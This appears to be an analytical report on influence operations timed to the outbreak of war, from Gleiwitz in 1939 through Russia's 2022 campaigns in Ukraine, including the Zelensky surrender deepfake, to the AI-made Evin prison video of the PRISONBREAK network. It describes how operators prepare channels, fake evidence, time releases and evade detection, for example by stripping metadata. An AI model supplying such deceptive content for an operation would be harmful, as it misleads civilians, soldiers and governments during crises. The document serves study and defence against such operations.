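# AI-Enabled Influence Operations Timed to the Start of Armed Conflict

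## What it means to time an influence operation to the start of a war

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, usually with the organisers hiding their role. Such operations have accompanied wars for centuries. Some run in the background for years, while others peak on the day fighting starts because the people planning the attack, or someone they have told, also plan what people will hear about it. States have done this with radio broadcasts, leaflets and hacked phone apps, and have recently been able to use AI models to write the text and make the pictures.

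Wanless and Pamment (2019), in *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, reviewed the terms that industry, governments and the press use, found no common set, and argued for a broad definition. A broad definition is useful in wartime because an influence operation need not contain a lie. A true message from a concealed sender can have the same effect. Disinformation is a narrower term for false or misleading content from someone who knows that it is false or misleading. The US Congressional Research Service (2021) also defines disinformation by what the sender knows, so people who pass on a hoax because they believe it are spreading misinformation.

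The opening phase of a war runs from the last weeks before the attack to the first weeks after it. An operation is synchronised with the attack if its planners knew the military timetable.

### Why the opening phase matters

When a war starts, many people look for news at the same time. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the websites of the US-government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty recorded 13 million page views, 159 percent more than the day before and 248 percent more than a week earlier, according to USAGM's *Audiences turn to RFE/RL for truthful reporting about Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, a release from the broadcaster's parent agency. AIB's *Surge in Russian audiences for BBC News* (2022) shows a similar rise for the BBC. Its Russian-language site reached 10.7 million people that week, up from a weekly average of 3.1 million earlier in the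 year, and its Ukrainian site reached 3.9 million, up from 1.7 million.

Reliable reporting cannot grow at that rate. Brookings' *The online information ecosystem during the Israel-Gaza crisis* (2023) describes a supply and demand problem in which demand soars, credible information lags or does not exist yet, and false or exaggerated claims fill the gap. Credible information lags partly because few journalists are on the spot in the first hours and investigators have to match each piece of footage to a place and a time. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026), Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, describes how restrictions on commercial satellite images of the Middle East delayed that work during the 2026 war with Iran. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch says in the same article that his team can quickly spot the obvious fakes, but their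 volume slows it down. Convincing fakes also help anyone who wants to dismiss real footage as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend.

*As Russia invades Ukraine, social media users "fly to quality"* (CSMR, University of Michigan, 2022) reports that engagement with less trustworthy sites on Facebook and Twitter fell in the second half of February 2022, as it had early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Many people seem to react to a shock by turning to news organisations with a reputation to lose. But those organisations can help less in the first hours, when they know little themselves.

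A government may decide within hours of an invasion whether to keep fighting. German troops crossed the Danish border at 04.15 on 9 April 1940, and by 06.00 the Danish government had decided to stop fighting, according to Bunkermuseum Hanstholm's *9th April 1940*. Soldiers deciding whether to hold a position, families whether to leave and foreign governments whether to send help may have longer, perhaps days, but they often have to choose before anyone has exposed a lie. A false story can therefore serve its purpose even if it collapses after two days.

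### Three tasks and five audiences

An influence operation before an attack is meant to create a pretext for it. On the night of 31 August 1939, SS men attacked the German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and made it look like the work of Poles. This was a false flag, an act that one side stages to look like the other side's. Alfred Naujocks, who led the raid, described his orders in a Nuremberg affidavit reproduced by the history website PHDN. He was to wait in Gleiwitz with five or six men for a code word, seize the station, and hold it long enough for a Polish-speaking German to broadcast a call to fight the Germans. Reinhard Heydrich, the SS security chief, had told him that proof of Polish attacks was "needed for the foreign press, as well as for German propaganda purposes". The raid was one of a series that night, according to German History in Documents and Images'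 *Alleged War Guilt*, and Nazi propaganda went on to present the invasion as self-defence.

Once the attack begins, the aim becomes to cause shock and surrender. German forces printed a leaflet headed "OPROP!" (roughly, "Proclamation!") for the invasion of Denmark and dropped it from aircraft that same morning. *Besættelsestiden 1940-1945* (Olesen, 2014), a history of the occupation, reprints the text. The German commander, General Kaupisch, addressed Danish soldiers and civilians together in clumsy Danish. He falsely claimed that Germany was forestalling a British attack, warned that resistance would be useless and that his forces would break it, asked army posts to contact the German commanders at once, and urged everyone else to carry on with their daily work. Germany actually wanted control of the Norwegian fjords, and Denmark lay on the way.

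The fighting ended within hours, but that does not show the leaflet worked, because the Danish government also faced an ultimatum and German bombers over Copenhagen. Messages and force arrive together at the start of a war, so the effect of the messages is very hard to isolate.

Once the attack is public, the attacker turns to shaping how other countries react. In November 2021, an American living in Moscow claimed on YouTube that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had links to biological weapons, but hardly anyone noticed. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that on the day Russia invaded, three months later, ten news sites under Russian control or influence simultaneously ran stories that pointed back to "last year's report". The old video made a new accusation look established while foreign governments were deciding how to respond.

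These tasks overlap. Heydrich had foreign editors in mind when he ordered a pretext, and Kaupisch put a pretext into a demand for surrender. It helps to ask who has to believe a message, and what they could then do:

- The attacked public can flee, panic, turn on its government or support the defence.
- Its soldiers can surrender or desert.
- Its leaders can capitulate, or lose hours finding out which reports are true.
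- Third countries decide on weapons, sanctions and votes at the United Nations.
- The attacker's own public has to accept the war and its costs.

Microsoft's analysts identified four audiences for Russian operations in 2022: Russians, Ukrainians, Americans and Europeans, and the populations of nonaligned countries. Soldiers and leaders belong in separate categories because an attacker may need to sway only a few of them. A single garrison commander can surrender, or a cabinet can vote to stop fighting, without the public having a say.

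### The foreknowledge test

Much of what circulates in the first days of a war was not planned in advance. A government press office or a team of paid commenters can start posting minutes after the first news, even with no warning. DFRLab's *How to consume information in times of conflict* (2024) points out that ordinary users speculate about what has happened and what comes next, some innocently and some with malice. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a spike of rumours and scams in crises of every sort. Some accounts fabricate war footage simply because platforms pay for views. Any of this can look like a synchronised operation from outside when many accounts make similar claims within the same hour.

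To tell whether an operation was timed to the start of a war, analysts can check whether its material shows that the operators knew about the attack before it was public. This requires an independent source for the time of the attack, a trustworthy time stamp for the material, and an estimate of how long the material took to make.

In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) applied these steps to a fake video of an Israeli air strike on a Tehran prison in June 2025. They compared the time of the post with the time of the strikes, which Human Rights Watch had established from satellite images, heat readings and informed sources, and found that the video was posted while bombs were reportedly still falling. They also considered other explanations, including that a professional team had worked very fast without advance notice, which they judged less likely but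 did not rule out. They did not claim to have proved who ran the operation.

One weakness of the test is that preparation can look like foreknowledge. Shortly after the first explosions of the February 2026 war, an Iranian prayer-time app sent its users a burst of alerts that began "Help has arrived". Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, reasoned that the hackers must have had access to the app's systems beforehand, probably for weeks or months. In *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran*, Schneier (2026) wrote that the speed suggested a government was responsible. Both inferences seem sound, but a hacker who already had access could in principle have waited for a war to break out and acted on the first news of it. The laboratories story has a similar gap. A video from November does not show that anyone knew the date of an invasion in February, and ten sites publishing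 together shows that they coordinated but not when they learned of the attack.

The test is weaker still when everyone expects the war, because a lucky guess can't be distinguished from advance knowledge. A positive result also does not identify the operator, since allies and contractors may know the date too. A negative result proves even less, because planners who know the date can hold everything back until the first reports of the war appear.

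AI can make an operation's timing weaker evidence that its makers knew of an attack in advance. A leaflet dropped on the morning of an invasion in 1940 was proof of preparation, because nobody could write, translate, print and load it in an hour. If software can produce a convincing clip in minutes, a clip that appears half an hour after a strike could have been made after the strike.

### Faster, better aimed, more effective

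Generative AI refers to models that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Developers train them on very large collections of existing material. A user types an instruction, such as a description of an airport on fire, and gets a result within seconds or minutes. Models that write text are called large language models. A deepfake is a video, image or recording, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen, such as a president announcing a surrender.

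Behavioural data are records of what people do, such as which apps they use, where they go, what they buy, whom they contact and what they post. They can reveal traits that a person has never stated. For example, a phone that is at a barracks every night probably belongs to a soldier. Microtargeting means using data about a person or small group to choose or write a message for them. An example would be writing separately to each member of a brigade and mentioning the town where that person's family lives. Sending one alert to every user of a prayer app is not microtargeting, although the choice of app does select an audience.

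Warnings about AI and influence operations often conflate the claims that AI speeds up production, improves targeting, and makes the operation more effective. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Speed is the easiest to check. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) contrasts older campaigns, which relied on large teams and manual scripts, with language models that produce adaptive content with very little human help. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of how far AI models will assist with real state-backed narratives, starts from the observation that current models write persuasive, platform-ready posts in dozens of languages at marginal cost. To check speed, a researcher needs the time and cost per item with and without AI, at equal quality.

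Speed probably matters more in the opening phase than at other times, because verified news soon arrives. Quick production most helps those who learn of the attack from the news, including the attacked government. An attacker who knows the date gains the least from it, having had weeks to prepare.

The IFRC (2026), the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, warns that AI can automate the search for vulnerable groups and use large datasets to exploit people psychologically. This warning is about what AI can do. To show that such targeting matters in a war, someone would need evidence that an operator had the data, drew correct inferences from it, and influenced people more with a tailored message than with the best single message for everyone.

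Effect is the hardest of the three to establish. *InfoOps Bench* treats persuasive power separately from scale and cites experiments in which AI-generated content shifted people's attitudes. But changing an answer on a questionnaire is a much smaller step than deciding to desert. A large output also does not guarantee an audience. The network behind the Tehran prison video followed it with posts urging residents to go and free the prisoners, and Fittarelli and colleagues found that, with one exception, these drew virtually no organic engagement. Proving an effect requires comparing people who saw the material with similar people who did not, which almost nobody can do in the first days of a war.

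Each kind of evidence on these questions has a characteristic weakness. Governments at war know their own timetables best but also have the strongest reasons to misstate them. Independent investigators can reconstruct who posted what and when, but platforms hold the account data that would show who was behind the posts. Technology companies have such data but choose what to publish, and they can see activity on their own services better than its effects. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it could not evaluate the broader strategic impact of Russia's efforts in Ukraine. Leaked files show what operators planned or offered to clients, which may exceed what they delivered. Counts of suspect posts depend on who flags them. Brookings (2026) found more than 5,000 user-written notes on X that mentioned AI-generated content in the first weeks of the 2026 Iran war, but cautioned that the notes do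 not establish that anyone had used AI. Simulations allow a clean comparison, but they do not observe real people. *IO Factory* (2026), for example, measures influence as how much further a simulated population moves towards the campaign's goal than it does in a run without operators. Experiments use real people, but mostly in peacetime, and the participants know they are in a study.

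## Georgia 2008, Crimea 2014 and Ukraine 2022: operations mostly without AI

Russia sent troops into Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, and each time there were also hacked websites, false official statements or covert online accounts. The one prominent deepfake appeared in March 2022, three weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. People did almost everything else with cameras, stolen access and ordinary software, so these cases are a baseline for judging what AI has changed since.

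### Georgia, August 2008

On 20 July 2008 a denial-of-service attack took down the website of Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, by flooding it with requests from many computers at once. Open war over the breakaway region of South Ossetia began on the night of 7–8 August, when Georgian forces shelled its capital, Tskhinvali, and Russian troops moved in. Over the next few days attackers blocked government and news sites and covered the Foreign Ministry's page with pictures likening Saakashvili to Hitler. The ministry moved its announcements to a Google blog.

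Savage and Torruella (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, cite a retired US Army colonel's view that the cyberattacks on Georgia began before the conventional attacks and then kept pace with them. The US Cyber Consequences Unit, an American research group, concluded in 2009 that civilians had carried out the cyberattacks but that the organisers had advance notice of Russia's military plans. If so, Georgia is an early case in which outsiders knew the timetable. Dubov (2022) places Georgia in a series of cases, from Estonia in 2007 to Ukraine in 2022, in which cyberattacks preceded and accompanied riots, provocations or military force.

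### Crimea, February to April 2014

Armed men in uniforms without insignia seized Crimea's parliament on 27 February 2014. On 4 March President Vladimir Putin told reporters that they were local self-defence forces, a denial that Russia maintained for about six weeks without using forged images. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March, after a referendum held under occupation, and on 17 April Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had backed the local units.

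The Washington Post reported in 2017 that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had also run accounts under invented names on Facebook and its Russian counterpart VKontakte, posing as ordinary Ukrainians. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public sources, argues in *Belling the cat. Metadata and manipulation* that Putin's denials worked even though they were absurd, because they sowed doubt and division among foreign governments about how to respond. His judgement is informed, but those governments had other reasons to hesitate, including trade with Russia and fear of a wider war.

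### Threats and false alarms in Ukraine, January and February 2022

On the night of 13–14 January 2022, hackers attacked more than 70 Ukrainian government websites and broke into ten of them, according to Ukraine's security service (SSU, 2022). By then Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near the border, according to *Ukrainian Ministry Accuses Russia Of Being Behind Cyberattack*. The hackers posted a message in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish that claimed Ukrainians' personal data had become public and told them to "be afraid and wait for the worst" (Taylor, 2022, in Fortune).

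The SSU found no leak of personal data. CCDCOE's *Cyber operations against government systems in Ukraine (January 2022)*, a case record from a NATO-accredited research centre, reports that most of the sites were working again within hours. Within days, investigators found WhisperGate, a wiper (a program that destroys a computer's data). Ukrainian officials suspected that the message was cover for it.

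*Attack on government websites*, by the Ukrainian government's Center for Strategic Communications and Information Security, dates the first media report of the attack to 04:04, on a site that the Center calls a disinformation channel. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti followed ten minutes later, and Ukrainian media only in the morning. The Center treats this as a sign of Russian involvement, but it is a weak one, since the Center also says that the news had appeared first on social networks, where any night editor could have found it. The message's references to painful episodes in Polish-Ukrainian history are more telling. They looked like an attempt to blame Poland, but the Center's Polish colleagues judged that no native speaker had written the Polish text.

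A month later, on the morning of 15 February, many Ukrainians, including soldiers and police officers, received text messages warning that cash machines would not work that evening, according to press reports cited in the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Serhiy Demedyuk* (2022). *Defense ministry, state banks suffer 'powerful' cyberattack* (Korniienko, 2022) reported that at 3 p.m. the websites of the defence ministry, the armed forces and the country's two largest banks stopped responding. The two banks had 26 million customers between them. One of them, PrivatBank, denied sending the messages, and police found no phishing links in them, according to The Record's *DDoS attacks hit Ukrainian government websites* (2022). Fraud was therefore probably not the aim. The senders seem to have wanted to start a run on the banks, so that frightened customers would add to the damage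 by emptying the cash machines.

The order of events is good evidence of coordination, because whoever warned of a failure in the morning probably knew about the attack planned for the afternoon, but it does not show that the senders knew when Russia would invade. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre attributed the attack on the banks to the GRU, as Savage and Torruella report, and the Kremlin denied involvement.

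There was no run on the banks. *The Cyberattack on Ukraine* (Szydłowski and Zaniewicz, 2022) credits quick repairs, clear communication from the banks, and eight years of similar attacks, which had made Ukrainians harder to frighten. It also notes that the text messages came from Polish numbers. The senders may have been trying a second time to implicate Poland, or may have used Polish numbers because bulk messages were easy to buy there.

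### Staged evidence, 18 to 22 February

On the afternoon of 18 February the leaders of the two Russian-backed separatist "people's republics" in eastern Ukraine posted videos on Telegram urging women, children and the elderly to leave for Russia. Denis Pushilin, the Donetsk leader, claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was about to order an attack. Pushilin said the evacuation was therefore starting "today, on February 18", according to The Moscow Times' *Information War Rages Ahead of Feared Russian Invasion* (2022). Ukraine denied planning any attack.

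Aric Toler of Bellingcat checked the videos' metadata, the details that a camera or program stores inside a file. According to Meduza's *Metadata reveals that DNR and LNR leaders recorded evacuation announcements*, both videos dated from 16 February. Most social networks strip metadata from uploads, but Telegram sometimes leaves it in place, and the separatists had not removed it.

The file dates are the clearest evidence from these weeks. Two leaders' recordings carried the same date, so a badly set clock is an unlikely explanation, and Pushilin named a day that had not yet come, which shows that he had scheduled the emergency. The practical arrangements also looked inadequate. The separatist authorities spoke of moving more than 700,000 people, while a source in the governor's office of the neighbouring Russian region of Rostov mentioned temporary housing for up to 15,000.

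Still, the metadata proves only that the two men knew about the evacuation, not that they knew Russia would invade on 24 February. The recording date was also one of the days Washington had suggested Russia might invade. That would fit an invasion plan that was delayed by a week, but it could be a coincidence.

Also on 18 February, the Donetsk separatists' militia released what it presented as film of Polish-speaking saboteurs trying to blow up a tank of chlorine at a sewage works. Euromaidan Press' *The busted info ops driving Russia's false flag pretexts for invading Ukraine* (2022) dates the file to 8 February and the folder containing it to 4 February. The Taipei Times (2022) reports that the makers took the sound of explosions from a video of a Finnish military exercise and cut out some excited "ooohs" from the recruits.

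On 21 February Putin recognised the two republics as independent states. The next day pro-Russian journalists filmed a burnt car near Donetsk containing three bodies, which they presented as civilians killed by a Ukrainian roadside bomb. One skull had straight cuts across it. Waters showed the footage to an explosives expert and forensic pathologists. The experts concluded that the injuries did not fit a bomb and that someone had performed autopsies on the bodies before they burned in the car. Bingle (2023), in *Information Warfare & Ukraine*, lists other signs of staging that Bellingcat found: the car had no number plates, there was little broken glass, and the holes in the bodywork were round, like bullet holes.

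The scene was probably meant for both English-speaking and Russian audiences, since an American based in Donetsk filmed it in English and Russian-speaking crews filmed it for Russian television. Bingle thinks the local authorities and the Russian government most likely staged it together, but considers this unproven.

Amateur and professional investigators were waiting for material like this, partly because American and British officials had publicly predicted it. Eliot Higgins, Bellingcat's founder, called the fakes "dumb and lazy" in the Taipei Times. He thought foreign audiences were mostly immune to them, while Russian viewers, especially older ones, tended to believe what they saw on state television. He cited no survey, but a clip that Twitter users debunk within hours can still persuade evening news viewers who never see the correction. Russia also did not need to persuade foreign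 governments before it attacked. Bellingcat published its full report on the burnt car on 28 February, four days after the invasion began.

### From the eve of the invasion to mid-March

On 23 February, denial-of-service attacks hit the websites of Ukraine's cabinet, parliament, foreign ministry and security service. Savage and Torruella put this about 12 hours before Putin ordered the invasion. The same day, Microsoft detected a wiper it calls FoxBlade, aimed at 19 government bodies and infrastructure operators, and attributed it to a group within Russian military intelligence. A date inside one sample suggested that the wiper was built on 28 December 2021. These attacks are the best evidence from before the invasion of an operation synchronised with it. They were mostly sabotage, however, and their value for influence lay in making it harder for the public to hear from the government.

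War on Fakes, a Telegram channel posing as a fact-checking service, also first appeared on 23 February. It had 161 subscribers at the end of that day and more than 625,000 two weeks later, according to DFRLab's *Russian Telegram channel embraces fact-checking tropes to spread disinformation* (2022). Its staff stamped images with the word "FAKE" in red letters and presented pro-Kremlin claims as fact-checks. TIME describes it as the most successful of Russia's early online campaigns. It reports that the channel soon averaged 20 million views a day and that Russian government accounts cited it widely. The British company Logically later identified a former journalist, Timofey Vasiliev, as the person behind it.

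An enthusiast could have launched the channel one day before the invasion without knowing the date, since Russia had recognised the separatist republics two days before the launch and much of the world expected war. (TIME gives the launch date as the day of the invasion itself, which would leave no advance timing to explain.) The evidence of organisation after the attack is stronger. Eurozine's *Weaponized OSINT* identifies two batches of regional copies of the channel, created on 26 February and 1 March.

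Once the fighting began, rumours spread that Zelensky had fled Kyiv. On the evening of 25 February he posted a phone video shot in the street outside his office, with his prime minister and closest aides beside him, and said they were all still there. The next morning he posted another, denying that he had told the army to lay down its arms. Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, then claimed that Zelensky had left for Lviv and had recorded his videos in advance. Volodin kept the rumour going by casting doubt on a genuine recording rather than faking one, an example of the liar's dividend.

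Some Russian material was ready when the troops crossed the border, notably the story about American biological laboratories. Microsoft found that more than 300 Russian-sponsored websites promoted it within two weeks. But the Word file that Gelava (2022) traced in *Telegram channels amplified document falsely justifying Russian invasion* dated from 25 February and started circulating on the 26th, after the invasion had begun. The delay suggests that the Russian government had not prepared its whole case in advance.

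On 7 March, Russia's mission to the United Nations publicly claimed that a maternity hospital in Mariupol was empty and in military use. Russian forces bombed the hospital on 9 March. Microsoft reports that when UN officials expressed concern, a Russian representative dismissed it as "fake news" and cited the earlier claim. Given the dates, planners may have prepared an excuse for a target they had already chosen, or a false report about the building may have led to the strike.

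Ukrainians also spread false stories. On the first day of the war, social media users credited one fighter pilot, the "Ghost of Kyiv", with shooting down six Russian aircraft, and a popular clip said to show him came from a flight simulator. Official Ukrainian accounts helped spread the story, and the air force admitted on 30 April that the pilot was a legend. Zelensky also announced that the border guards on Snake Island, who had sworn at a Russian warship over the radio, had all died. Days later the navy confirmed that they were alive in Russian captivity. Officials may have been wrong about Snake Island because of the confusion of the first hours, but they found the pilot myth useful. Both stories raised morale, and neither required advance knowledge.

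### The surrender deepfake of 16 March

Ukraine's communications centre warned on 2 March that the country's enemies might be preparing a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). Such a deepfake appeared on 16 March.

According to Thalen's *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender*, hackers altered the text running along the bottom of a live broadcast on the television channel Ukraine 24 and placed the video on the website of Segodnya, a Russian-language Ukrainian tabloid. The running text told Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the text also claimed that Zelensky had tried to take the eastern region of Donbas, failed, and fled Kyiv. This revived the rumour from February.

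In the video, which ran for about a minute, a likeness of Zelensky stood at a podium in a green sweatshirt and told Ukrainians that being president had not been so easy. The Telegraph's *Deepfake video of Volodymyr Zelensky surrendering surfaces on social media* (2022) reports that he announced the return of Donbas to Russia and said that his army had failed. Entrepreneur's *A deepfake video of Volodymyr Zelenskyy circulates on social networks* gives a fuller translation, in which he adds that there is no tomorrow, at least for him, and says goodbye. He advises his listeners to put down their weapons, go back to their families and live, as he intends to do. The script was better crafted than the picture, because it gave soldiers permission to go home, in the name of the one person entitled to grant it, instead of threatening them.

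The deepfake of Zelenskyy convinced few people in Ukraine. The lips matched the words passably, but viewers noticed that the accent was off, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). Wired describes a strangely motionless figure whose face did not match its body. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) adds that the head was the wrong size. A copy on a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel had a creation time two hours before its upload, which suggests that the makers finished the file the same day but does not show how long they had worked on it.

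Ukraine 24 announced that "enemy hackers" had broken in, and within minutes Zelensky posted a video of his own. He called the fake a childish provocation and said that Ukrainians would not lay down their arms. The large American platforms removed the clip. Users on VKontakte spread its message further, and some Russian commenters argued that the crude fake was real, suggesting that Zelensky had made it himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

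Nobody has established who made it. Mandiant, an American security company, found that a wiper attack hit a Ukrainian organisation around the same time. The program was set to run three hours before Zelensky was due to speak. Mandiant's analysts could not link the two, according to Dark Reading's *Pro-Russian Information Operations Escalate in Ukraine War*.

The video's timing probably hurt the operation as much as its quality did. By mid-March Kyiv had held out for three weeks, and Ukrainians had grown used to regular videos from their president. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian defence technology, told Wired that a more professional video could have caused a lot of confusion if it had appeared early in a more successful advance on Kyiv. Even this one might have done some harm on the night of 25 February, when Russian troops were at the edge of the capital. That is a guess, but a better-prepared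 attacker would aim for such a moment.

### Preparation, access and realism

Several of the items from 2022 have their own dates, so it is possible to compare when they were created with when they were used.

| Material | Date of file or first upload | Put to use | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video about biological laboratories | 29 November 2021 | 24 February 2022 | 87 days |
| Chlorine sabotage film | 8 February | 18 February | 10 days |
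| Evacuation speeches | 16 February | 18 February | 2 days |
| Document justifying the invasion | 25 February | 26 February | 1 day |
| Surrender deepfake | 16 March | 16 March | 2 hours |

The gaps shrink as the war gets under way. Five items are too few to establish a trend, but Microsoft's analysts had the same impression and described the later Russian efforts as rushed, with less time to plan.

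Preparation also meant having channels ready. CTV News' *Pro-Russia online operatives falsely claimed Zelenskyy committed suicide* quotes a Mandiant analyst, Alden Wahlstrom, who saw known groups use long-established accounts and websites to target Ukraine during the invasion. His colleague Sam Riddell told Dark Reading that a set of pro-Russian outlets had been able to "flip a switch" when the war began. An Iranian network also impersonated a Russian foreign policy thinker on the eve of the war, apparently to divide Russia from Israel. CyberScoop's *Mandiant* reports that a pro-Chinese network later took up the laboratories story. Google's *Fog of War* (2023) found spikes in Russian influence activity during the build-up, at the invasion and again when Russia mobilised troops, though some may have been quick reactions to events.

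Realism seems to have mattered much less than preparation and access. The deepfake reached a national audience because hackers controlled a broadcaster's news ticker, where plain text could have carried the same claim. The texts about cash machines were believable because a real outage followed. War on Fakes grew because it used the format of fact-checking and official accounts repeated its claims. In Crimea, a flat denial by a head of state was enough.

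But investigators can only describe the fakes they caught, and they caught these because the operators were careless. Metadata exposed the evacuation speeches and the chlorine film. Removing it takes a few seconds, and if the operators had done so, Toler could only have suspected that the two videos were fake. The case histories therefore overstate how clumsy such operations are, though nobody can estimate by how much. They also omit operations that failed without anyone noticing. The laboratories video would have remained obscure if nobody had revived it, and Russian operators may have planted many similar stories that they never used.

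The evidence on effects is worse. Ukrainian soldiers did not surrender en masse, but that could reflect the state of the fighting, distrust of anything Russian, or Zelensky's daily presence on their phones, and no case history can separate these explanations. Wahlstrom considered the success of the operations hard to gauge. Microsoft estimated that Russian influence operations increased the spread of Russian propaganda after the war began by 216 percent in Ukraine and 82 percent in the United States. But people were looking for far more news of every kind in those weeks, and someone who opens a Russian article may be a sceptic or a journalist.

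Nearly all the investigations of 2022 came from Ukrainian agencies, Western companies and Western research groups, which were looking mainly for Russian operations. The Ghost of Kyiv is documented because the story was famous and the Ukrainian air force admitted it was a myth. If Ukraine or its allies ran covert operations in the same weeks, these investigators were unlikely to find them.

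## Iran in June 2025 and February 2026: operations timed to air strikes

Two influence operations against Iran probably came from the Israeli or American side, whose operations investigators had examined less often than Russia's. In June 2025 a network of fake X accounts posted an AI-made video of an air strike on a Tehran prison while Israel was still bombing the prison. In February 2026, soon after the first explosions of a new war, hackers began using a hacked prayer app to urge Iranian soldiers to desert. The app could reach far more people than the X accounts, but no published report on the hack mentions AI.

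### The PRISONBREAK network

Israel began bombing Iranian military and nuclear sites early on 13 June 2025, and the war ended with a ceasefire on 24 June. Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University, had noticed 37 X accounts that posted at the same hours, used the same strings of hashtags and had stolen profile pictures. He referred them to the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to human rights. Fittarelli and colleagues at the lab extended the list to 53 accounts and named the network PRISONBREAK.

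All but one of the accounts date from 2023, but about 99.5 percent of the network's posts came from January 2025 onward. Roughly half the accounts had email addresses at the same obscure domain. At least three quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone. Activity rose at about 10:30 Tehran time and fell after 18:30. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded with high confidence that a professional team ran the network, and unrelated people seem unlikely to share all these habits. The creation dates are weaker evidence, because dealers sell old accounts and the operators may have bought theirs shortly before they started posting.

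On 13 June the network shared at least nine posts with images or videos of alleged unrest, including a burning military vehicle and soldiers on a Tehran rooftop. These are the only posts that bear on whether the operators knew when the war would start, and they are weak evidence. Fittarelli and colleagues give the day of the posts but not the time, and any group hostile to the Iranian government would have shared such footage after news of the bombing broke. In one passage the researchers call the videos likely AI-made, but in another they write that they could not verify them and that some may be AI-made. The second, more cautious description seems right.

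Over the next ten days the operators tried several ways of making the government look finished:

- On 15 June they told Iranians to withdraw their money from cash machines, much as the senders of the Ukrainian text messages had tried to start a run on the banks in 2022. At least two posts showed queues at banks with signs of AI generation, such as a body that blurs and loses its shape.
- On 16 June they posted a screenshot of a supposed BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country. The BBC confirmed that it had never published it.
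- From 20 to 22 June they urged people to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at eight every evening, and posted at least nine videos of neighbourhoods supposedly doing so.

The balcony videos drew between 20,000 and 60,000 views each, far more than the network's usual posts. At least some needed no AI. The operators cropped other people's clips, claimed to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods, or laid the sound of one video over the footage of another.

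### Evin prison, 23 June

Evin is the Tehran prison where Iran holds many of its political prisoners. Israel bombed it on 23 June, ten days into the war and one day before the ceasefire. Iranian authorities said 80 people died. The sequence below combines Human Rights Watch's times for the strikes with time stamps Fittarelli and colleagues collected from X.

| Tehran time | Minutes after first strike | Event |
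|---|---|---|
| 11:17 | 0 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | 35 | A PRISONBREAK account reports an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | 48 | Another account in the network posts an AI-made video of the entrance blowing up |
| 12:06 | 49 | The earliest aftermath video that the researchers found from an ordinary user appears |
| 12:09 | 52 | A PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the explosions, and a separate pro-Israeli account posts an AI-made video of the prison on fire |
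| 12:18 | 61 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | 79 | The network starts calling on people to go to Evin and free the prisoners |

The fake video appeared only a minute before an ordinary user's genuine footage, but it had the advantage of showing the explosion itself, while the genuine footage showed only the damage. Several international news outlets republished the fake as real before BBC Persian identified it as fabricated. The operators also tagged broadcasters in other posts, apparently hoping they would republish those too, and put the clip into a counterfeit BBC Persian news summary.

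The network called on people to march on the prison and assured them that "the area is safe". Almost nobody outside the network engaged with these calls. Only a professionally edited video drew much attention, with 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The network posted it within an hour of the last strike, and it mixed AI-made images with apparently real footage of guards abusing prisoners.

Even those numbers are hard to interpret. The operators posted in X discussion groups, including a Persian-language one whose 17,600 members promise to follow each other back, and they may have paid for promotion. Iran blocks X, so readers there need special software to reach it, and many of the viewers may have lived abroad.

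No crowd freed the prisoners, but that is weak evidence that the posts were unpersuasive. People had good reasons to stay away from a building that Israel had just bombed, and Iranian security forces took control of the area that afternoon and moved the inmates elsewhere. The network did better at fooling editors, who could republish a clip without going to the prison.

### Who ran the network

Fittarelli and colleagues compared three hypotheses using analysis of competing hypotheses, a method from intelligence analysis. An analyst lists the evidence, marks whether each item fits each hypothesis, and gives most weight to items that fit some hypotheses and contradict others.

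The researchers judged it most likely that the Israeli government ran the operation, directly or through a contractor. All ten items on their list fit this conclusion. The network's posts closely followed Israel's military actions, its working hours were consistent with an office in the Middle East, and its aim matched that of other campaigns that investigators had attributed to Israel. It also seemed to coordinate with the pro-Israeli account that posted the burning prison, whose presenter is an openly AI-generated Iranian woman. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted the fake explosion about an hour after it appeared and never retracted it.

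Fittarelli and colleagues gave a medium-high likelihood that the United States was behind the operation. Washington had the technical means and might have known about the strikes in advance, and President Donald Trump had posted in support of regime change the day before. But the working hours and the promotion of a pro-Israeli account fit an American operation less well. They also noted that American officials apparently did not know in advance about Israel's strike on Hamas leaders in Qatar that September.

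They considered any other government unlikely, mainly because it would probably not have known that Israel was about to bomb Evin.

The list of ten is weaker than it looks. It counts "prior knowledge" of Israeli operations and "synchronized timing" separately, although the researchers inferred the knowledge largely from the timing. Skill with AI and fluent Persian fit all three hypotheses equally well, so they don't help distinguish between them. Sa'ar's repost shows that he liked the video, but it is weak evidence of involvement because news outlets with no part in the operation also shared it.

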